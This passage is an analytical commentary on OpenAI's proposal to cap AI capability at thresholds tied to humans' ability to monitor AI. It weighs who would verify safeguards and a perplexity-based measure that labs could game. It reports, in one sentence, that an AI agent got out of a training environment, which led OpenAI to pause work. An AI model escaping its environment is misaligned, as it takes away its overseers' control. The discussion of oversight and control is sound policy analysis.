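OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, would put a burden on developers at a different stage. Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their main rule, quoted by Downes (2026) in a commentary with the same title, is that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

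The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggests measuring how close a model is to a limit by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI would base the first limit on humans' ability to keep monitoring AI behaviour.

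The word "demonstrating" clearly puts the burden on the developer. But Constantin notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without someone to check, it is unclear who the developer would demonstrate anything to. "Sufficient" also needs a standard of proof, and two honest experts could disagree about whether the same monitoring system was good enough.

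Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had described a version of the idea the week before. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises it as laboratories individually adopting common limits and committing not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On that reading, the laboratory that bears the burden of proof also decides whether it has met that burden. An outside reviewer could argue that the monitoring no longer worked, but the laboratory could reject the argument and carry on, so objections would still be only advisory.

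Downes is too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, since a public commitment gives employees and journalists something to hold a company to, and OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes stop. According to Constantin, the company says it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", because an AI agent had got out of a training environment. But OpenAI chose that pause itself, so it doesn't show what the company would do if outsiders wanted a pause and its own leaders didn't.

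The choice of measure could itself cause disputes. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes OpenAI's publication of its figures and adds Anthropic's. But the score reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan argues that the score therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that laboratories could game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stay under the limit, and so avoid the burden of proof, while its model became considerably more dangerous.

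The proposal covers progress to greater capability, so the English-only objection would fall outside it. A model below the next capability threshold can still have weak filters, and a developer could comply with every limit and release that model to the public on the planned day.

Amodei's November essay outlines legislation instead of a voluntary agreement. Its principles include testing and auditing, limits on the speed of AI development, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Anthropic has already begun to admit such evaluators. They would be well placed to notice that a laboratory's monitoring had stopped working before it crossed a threshold. The laboratories could give an evaluator's objection more weight by naming, before any of them reaches a threshold, an outside body to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, and by agreeing not to cross the threshold until that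 body has ruled.
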